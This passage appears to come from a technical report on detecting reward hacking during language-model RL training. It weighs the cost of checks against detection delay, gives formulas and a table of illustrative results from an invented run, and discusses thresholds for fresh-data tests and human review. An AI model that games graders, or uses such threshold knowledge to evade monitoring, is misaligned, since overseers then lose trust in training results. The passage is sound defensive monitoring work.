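A team can choose its threshold by weighing the cost of unnecessary checks against the cost of delay. Let a check cost $c$, let each step of undetected exploitation cost $d$, and let exploits begin at an average rate of $r$ per step. If false alarms across all environments come once in $A$ steps, the part of the average cost per step that depends on the threshold is

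$$\frac{c}{A}+r\,d\,\frac{\ln A}{J},$$

where $J$ is the information per step from the exploited environment. The first term is the cost of false alarms, and the second uses the first-order formula for the detection delay. The sum is smallest at

$$A=\frac{c\,J}{r\,d}.$$

In the invented run, $J$ is 0.184 nats times 0.47 effective rollouts per step, or about 0.086. If one exploit begins every 1,000 steps, the best thresholds give these results:

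| Cost of a check, in steps of delay | Steps between false alarms | False alarms in 1,000 steps | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 117 | 86 |
| 1 | 86 | 12 | 113 |
| 10 | 855 | 1.2 | 140 |
| 100 | 8,555 | 0.12 | 167 |

Making checks a thousand times cheaper only halves the delay. At the best threshold, the team always spends the same amount on false alarms per exploit, equal to the cost of $1/J$ steps of delay, or about 12 steps, so when checks are cheaper it can make more of them for the same money. A better signal shortens the delay much more. With the classifier that provides 0.98 nats per rollout, the delay falls from 113 steps to 25 when a check costs as much as one step of delay.

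Fresh-data tests and human checks need separate thresholds because they require very different amounts of resources. A test on 128 prompts uses an eighth of a step's rollouts and no weight update, so at Xiaomi's cost shares it is equivalent to about 0.07 training steps. If a step of delay counts the same as a step of training, the formula gives a limit of one false alarm every six steps. The loose threshold of two standard errors produces one about every 5.5 steps. Reading rollouts or repairing a grader takes more resources, which justifies a stricter threshold.

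The harm from delay is the hardest number to estimate. If the team would respond to an exploit by returning to a checkpoint from before it began, as Anthropic did in February, each step of delay adds at least one step of repeated training. The harm is greater if hacking spreads to other environments in the meantime. A tenfold error in $c$, $d$ or $r$ changes the delay by only about 27 steps, but it changes the number of checks tenfold. A team with few reviewers may therefore have to set the threshold by how many flags it can handle.

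Halme and Koivunen describe an older, Bayesian way to make the same trade-off, which minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. If a change that has not yet begun is equally likely to begin at each step, the best rule raises an alarm once the probability of a change crosses a fixed threshold. A developer can apply the same reasoning to a single flag. At a 21% chance of an exploit, postponing a check by 50 steps allows an expected 10.5 steps of undetected exploitation, so an immediate check is worthwhile if preventing those steps is worth more than the effort of checking. An environment with the same observed jump but only two prompts in the window has a 2.5% chance of an exploit. The same delay would then allow about 1.3 expected steps of exploitation, which would justify a fresh-data test but perhaps not an hour of a reviewer's time.
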